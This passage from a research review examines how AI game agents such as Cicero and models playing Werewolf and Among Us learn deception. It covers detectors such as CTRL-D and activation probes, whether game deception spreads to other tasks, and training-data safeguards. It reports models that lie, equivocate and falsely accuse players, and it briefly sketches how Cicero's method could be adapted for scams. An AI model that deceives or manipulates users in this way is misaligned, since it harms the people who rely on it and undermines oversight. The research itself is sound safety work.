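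Outside a game, people usually haven't agreed to any bluffing. In the supplement to their paper, Bakhtin and colleagues warn that a conversational agent may learn to nudge people towards an objective. They say that Cicero's possible manipulation is limited to plans in a board game, because those are the only intents that control its messages. But they accept that the same technology could serve good or bad ends, such as teaching someone a new skill or defrauding them of money.

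Cicero's intents are lists of orders, so they can't express a request for a bank transfer. But someone with a large set of sales or scam conversations could adapt the method by labeling each message with the action it was meant to produce, then training a model to write messages for a chosen action. They would also need a way to predict how victims respond, which is probably harder to build than the dialogue model.

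Bakhtin and colleagues call for more research on safeguards before anyone deploys such technology in the real world. They mention tools for recognising machine-written text and rules that make bots identify themselves. Park and colleagues also recommend laws requiring AI systems to be clearly distinguishable from people. Neither detection nor disclosure would stop an agent from misleading someone who knows it is an AI, but disclosure would let people decide how far to trust it.

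## Detecting learned deception and testing whether it spreads beyond the game

Game records are useful for testing lie detectors because the true roles in Werewolf and the later orders in Diplomacy reveal false claims and broken promises. Far fewer experiments have tested whether a model that learns to deceive in a game becomes less honest elsewhere, and none found so far uses records of human play.

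### Offers that look too good

*Should I Trust You?* describes CTRL-D, a detector that judges a Diplomacy offer by its likely consequences. A program first turns the message into two sets of orders: those the sender wants from the recipient and those the sender promises in return. CTRL-D then uses Cicero's value function to calculate three numbers:

Bait = uᵣ(âᵣ, âₛ) − uᵣ(aᵣ, âₛ)

Switch = uᵣ(âᵣ, âₛ) − uᵣ(âᵣ, aₛ)

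Edge = uₛ(âᵣ, aₛ) − uₛ(aᵣ, aₛ)

Here uᵣ and uₛ are the expected scores of the recipient and the sender. Orders with a hat are those in the offer, and orders without one are what each player might do instead. The recipient's alternative comes from Cicero's policy.

Suppose France plans to hold in Burgundy. Italy asks it to attack Munich and promises support, but could attack France instead. The scores below are invented.

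| Number | Comparison | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Bait | If Italy keeps its promise, France's gain from attacking Munich rather than holding | 0.22 − 0.17 = 0.05 |
| Switch | If France attacks Munich, its loss when Italy breaks the promise | 0.22 − 0.12 = 0.10 |
| Edge | If Italy breaks the promise, its gain from France having attacked Munich rather than held | 0.20 − 0.16 = 0.04 |

High values mean the offer is attractive, trusting it is risky and the sender could profit from a betrayal. Many honest alliances also produce high values, so the numbers measure the opportunity for deception rather than the intent to deceive. CTRL-D therefore feeds them into a classifier along with the message's wording, which it encodes with BERT, an older language model. The training data was about 1,800 messages from *It Takes Two to Lie*, in which senders had marked their own lies.

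The test used another 1,000 messages, including 80 lies. Precision is the share of flagged messages that were lies, and recall is the share of lies that the detector flagged.

| Detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), judging each message directly | 0.095 | 0.551 |
| Llama 3.1, comparing the message with Cicero's predicted orders | 0.147 | 0.065 |
| Earlier detector from *It Takes Two to Lie* | 0.263 | 0.171 |
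| CTRL-D | 0.950 | 0.238 |

CTRL-D flagged 20 messages, and 19 of them were lies. Llama caught more lies by flagging almost half of all messages, but its precision was barely above the 0.080 expected from flagging messages at random. Llama is a small model, so this result is weak evidence of how a current frontier model would do.

CTRL-D's one false alarm was a message in which Germany promised not to interfere with a Russian move. Germany could have gained by breaking the promise but kept it.

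Of the 61 lies that CTRL-D missed, 41 contained no proposal that the program could turn into orders. When the researchers corrected the orders for the other 20 by hand, recall rose only to 0.300. The stated aim was to maximise recall, so that players would get a warning about any possible deception, but the detector misses three lies in four, although it rarely raises a false alarm.

The precision figure is also based on only 20 flags, 19 of them correct, so the true precision could be as low as about 75 per cent. Because the training and test messages came from the same 12 games, the classifier may have learned the habits of particular players. There is no comparison with a classifier that uses only the wording, which would show how much the three numbers contribute.

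In a second test, on webDiplomacy games, reviewers compared flagged promises with the sender's final orders. They judged 72.7 per cent of CTRL-D's flags to be correct, compared with 28.2 per cent for the version of Llama that used predicted orders. This method counts a broken promise as a lie even if the sender was sincere when making it. It also can't measure recall, because the reviewers checked only the flagged messages.

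### Whether players use advice

A warning helps only if the player acts on it. In *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy*, Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) turned Cicero into an adviser and tested it in 12 games with 41 people. On each turn, they randomly assigned each player to receive advice on moves, advice on messages, both or neither. The adviser updated its suggestions whenever the player sent a message.

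| Players | Move advice accepted | Message advice accepted |
|---|---|---|
| New to Diplomacy | 32.6% | 6.3% |
| Experienced | 6.4% | 3.4% |

These rates understate the influence of the advice, because players often reworded a suggested message or used only part of a suggested set of moves. Players gained the most centres on turns when they had both kinds of advice. Having no advice had a small negative effect of about 0.05 centres per turn, and the effect of message advice alone was also negative. Novices received both kinds of advice in five games and finished four of them with more centres than they started with. Gu and colleagues conclude that advice can bring novices up to the level of experienced players, but 12 games is a small sample for such a strong conclusion.

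The adviser didn't warn players about lies, so the experiment shows only how people treat strategic advice from an AI. Experienced players ignored most of the advice, and they might ignore warnings about lies too. Some of the advice was evasive. After Italy captured Warsaw from Russia, the adviser suggested that Italy tell Russia, "I thought you were lying". Italy's player instead asked Turkey for support and held the city.

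During these games, players marked whether their own messages were true and guessed whether their opponents' were. Researchers could use the same procedure to show CTRL-D's warnings on randomly chosen turns and measure whether players catch more lies.

### Inferring hidden roles

In social deduction games, a detector can look for contradictions between what players claim and what has happened. *CSP4SDG* does this without training on any games. A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, sorts the game record into four kinds of statement. Evidence fixes a player's role, as when the game reveals a victim's identity. Phenomena narrow the possibilities, as when one failed card shows that a mission team included at least one spy. Assertions are firm claims, such as "I am Percival" (a special role in Avalon), and hypotheses are weaker signs, such as a vote against a team.

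The method removes every assignment of roles that contradicts the evidence or phenomena, and gives each remaining assignment a score:

S(a) = wⁿ(1 + Σh)

Here n is the number of assertions that are true under assignment a, w is a large weight, and Σh is the sum of the small weights of the hypotheses that fit a. Dividing each score by the total gives a probability.

Suppose Anna and Ben's mission fails, and only two assignments remain: either Anna is the spy or Ben is. A third player has firmly accused Ben, and a vote makes Anna look slightly suspicious. With invented weights of 10 for the assertion about Ben and 0.2 for the hypothesis about Anna, Ben's guilt scores 10 and Anna's 1.2, so the method puts the probability that Ben is the spy at 89 per cent. If the accuser is a spy who lied, the method has counted the lie as evidence, and it can correct this only when events or other players contradict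 the claim.

The table shows the average probability each method assigned to a player's true role in games where no good-side player lied about their role.

| Method | Avalon, public information | Avalon, as a loyal player | Mafia, public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o mini, reading the whole conversation | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.56 |
| Evidence and phenomena only | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
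| All four kinds of statement | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.73 |

With only public information, the full method does a little better than guessing. Most of a loyal player's advantage comes from hard facts rather than talk. In Mafia, the conversation could reduce the method's accuracy. When it had to pick the single most likely assignment, it got 90 per cent of roles right from evidence and phenomena alone, but 76 per cent after adding the players' suspicions.

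Larger language models, including GPT-4.1, did no better than GPT-4o mini at Avalon when working from public information. *CSP4SDG* attributes this to a conceptual limitation rather than a lack of capacity. That conclusion is too strong, because none of the models it tested was designed to reason at length before answering, and GPT-5 did far better than a smaller model on the televised Werewolf games. Players on the good side lied about a role in only four games, too few to show how well the method handles such lies.

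### Reading deception from a model's activations

When the player is a language model, researchers can also examine its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) did this in *Among Us*, using a text version of the video game of the same name. Five crewmates complete tasks on a spaceship while two impostors kill them and try to avoid suspicion in meetings. The players were language models that received the rules but no examples of deception.

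The researchers trained a linear probe, which calculates:

p = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is a list of 5,120 activations from the middle of Phi-4, a Microsoft model. The parameters w and b are learned, and σ turns the result into a probability of deception. One probe, trained on pairs of honest and dishonest text unrelated to the game, reached an AUROC of 0.984 on spoken statements in Among Us. AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a random deceptive example above a random honest one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Across all actions, most of which were not speech, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.653, but adding the model's written reasoning raised it to 0.948.

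Transfer in the other direction was mixed. Probes trained on the game detected dishonesty when a prompt told the model to be dishonest, but they did not work on TruthfulQA, a set of correct and incorrect answers to factual questions. A model may answer these questions incorrectly because it has learned a common misconception, which a probe for deliberate deception is unlikely to detect.

The results in the game have a serious weakness because the deception label was almost the same as the impostor label. A probe could score well by detecting that the model was playing an impostor, without distinguishing the impostor's lies from its true statements. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises the same problem for Werewolf and suggests testing detectors across related games. It also proposes giving a detector to one of two equally good players and checking whether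 that player then wins more than half the time, which would avoid labelling each lie.

A detector with a high AUROC can also miss much of the deception when few false alarms are allowed. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for false statements by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979, but caught only 56.8 per cent of deceptive runs at a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent, and 18.9 per cent at a rate of 1 per cent. If a detector with the first setting's rates read 1,000 game messages containing 50 lies, it would raise about 28 correct alarms and 19 false ones.

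In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 28 kinds of labelled examples, including deception games. The probes worked well outside games, but the mixed training data makes it hard to tell what the games contributed.

Detecting deception doesn't make it possible to remove it. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso found an internal feature of Llama 3.3 associated with honesty that separated impostors from crewmates with an AUROC of 0.967. When they changed such features during play, the impostors either behaved as before or produced nonsense. They also leave open whether simple probes would still work on a model trained to deceive better.

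### Does deception spread?

The worry is that training on deceptive play makes a model less honest in tasks where people expect honesty, such as answering a customer's question. Testing this requires a comparison with a copy of the model that receives the same amount of training on similar play without deception:

Δ = (H₁ − H₀) − (C₁ − C₀)

H₀ and H₁ are the model's rates of honest answers outside the game before and after training on deceptive play, and C₀ and C₁ are the same rates for a comparison copy trained without deceptive play. Δ is the change in the model's rate minus the change in the copy's. The copy is needed because almost any further training can change how a model answers. The hypothesis predicts that Δ is negative. If honesty fell from 80 to 70 per cent with deceptive play and from 80 to 76 per cent without it, Δ would be −6 percentage points.

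There is no measurement for human game records to put into this formula. The studies of Cicero, the Tencent Werewolf agent and Multi-agent KTO tested their agents in games. Multi-agent KTO would be a convenient place to start because its developers have the model from before and after fine-tuning on human games and could give both versions an honesty test.

The closest evidence comes from games that models played. A study by He and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B on AI-LieDar, which simulates conversations in which an assistant has a reason to hide bad news from a user. The untrained model told outright falsehoods in 62 per cent of conversations. The rate fell to 47 per cent after the model imitated winning turns by other models, and to 31 per cent after 240 updates of reinforcement learning. But during reinforcement learning, partial lies, such as concealing a fact or giving an evasive answer,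 rose from 27 to 45 per cent. The share of truthful answers showed no statistically clear change.

The model's behaviour in the games changed in a similar way. When it played the hidden side after reinforcement learning, it stated known falsehoods less often (7 per cent of speeches, down from 13) but accused players it knew to be innocent more often (40 per cent, up from 22). An accusation is harder to disprove than a factual claim, just as an evasive answer is harder to catch than a false one. So the model didn't become less truthful overall, but its way of deceiving may have carried over from the games.

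The experiment had no comparison copy trained on games without deception, so it can't show that deceptive play caused the shift. The model also played the majority side, where sharing information and checking claims helped it win. This may have offset some of the effect of learning to deceive. Training one copy only on the hidden side and another only on the majority side would help separate the effects of each role.

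Emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples changes a model's behaviour much more widely, is a further reason for concern. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) applies the idea to dishonesty. In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2026), models fine-tuned to show narcissistic, psychopathic or Machiavellian traits told an average of 1.44 self-serving lies in a deception task, compared with 1.03 for the original models. Honesty that benefited others fell only slightly, from 2.41 to 2.31. But this training targeted antisocial traits directly, whereas Diplomacy messages are mostly about fleets and supply centres and are seldom lies.

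### Deception as a move that belongs to the game

A model may instead learn that deception belongs to a particular kind of game. People usually make this distinction, and most Diplomacy players don't go home and lie to their families. In the records that an imitation model learns from, false promises always appear alongside powers, orders and game years, so nothing in them trains the model to lie when asked about a medicine.

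In support of this view, the deception that He and colleagues' model learned didn't help it against an unfamiliar opponent, so at least some of it was very specific. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso argue that training models to deceive in Among Us is relatively low-risk, because the deception would stay in the game and the models wouldn't be better at economically valuable work. They did not test this, and they accept that the mechanisms of deception can generalise.

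The boundaries of a game are also less obvious to a model than to a human player. A salesperson bargaining over a used car has incentives much like a Diplomacy player's, but the buyer hasn't agreed to play a game. *Four Bridges* (2026) speculates that models express a learned disposition to deceive wherever similar incentives arise. In its game, every frontier model tested behaved deceptively, at rates from 6 to 100 per cent and an average of 73 per cent. The study didn't train models on games and then measure their behaviour elsewhere, so it doesn't test the speculation. It does show that models can deceive in a new game without special training on it.

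A probe trained outside the game worked inside it, which is consistent with a shared mechanism. But a model could represent deception the same way in both settings and still deceive only when playing.

### Safeguards in the training data

Removing lies from the training data is the obvious precaution, but current detectors are too weak to do it well. Deleting the 20 messages that CTRL-D flagged would reduce the share of lies in its test set from 8.0 to 6.2 per cent. Deleting everything that Llama flagged directly would remove nearly half the messages, and 6.6 per cent of the rest would still be lies. Cicero's developers did not compare the honesty of agents trained with and without their lie-score filter.

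A filter for false statements would also miss much of the deception. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski, 2026) studied 1,100 games of Among Us between language models and found that the models deceived mainly by equivocating rather than telling outright lies.

Another approach is to keep the lies in the training data but label them. It is best to collect the labels during play, as Peskov and colleagues did with people. *WOLF* (2025) does the same for games between language models, recording how both the speaker and the other players judge each statement. Researchers can then add the label to the input for each message and always set it to "truthful" when the trained model plays, much as Cicero's developers did with the player rating. None of the studies here tested whether this makes a model more honest. The model could also still lie on request, since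 anyone who controls the input could change the label.

Removing lies from the training data may also make an agent worse at recognising them, and CTRL-D needed marked lies for its training. A sensible compromise would be to let the model read every message but train it to write only the truthful ones. If Italy falsely promised to help France, the model would still learn to predict that Italy won't help, but it would not be trained to write the promise. To measure the trade-off, researchers could train agents on complete, filtered and partly masked records, then count the lies each agent tells and catches.

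Restricting access to human records protects the players' privacy, but probably does less to prevent deceptive agents. He et al. trained a deceptive model without such records, and Golechha and Garriga-Alonso published 400 complete games along with their software. Tight restrictions could also hinder research on detection, because the second test of CTRL-D depended on Meta giving the researchers access to its Diplomacy data. Releasing a trained agent deserves more caution than releasing a small set of labelled lies, because the agent can deceive people without further work.

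Developers can also intervene after training. *Four Bridges* reports that adjusting the activations of Qwen3.6-27B towards honesty reduced deception in its game, and larger adjustments reduced it further. Training a model for honesty with adversarial examples worked about as well. The other players believed the adjusted model's warnings more often than those of the model trained for honesty, which were shorter. The players' scepticism limited how much honest behaviour changed the outcome.
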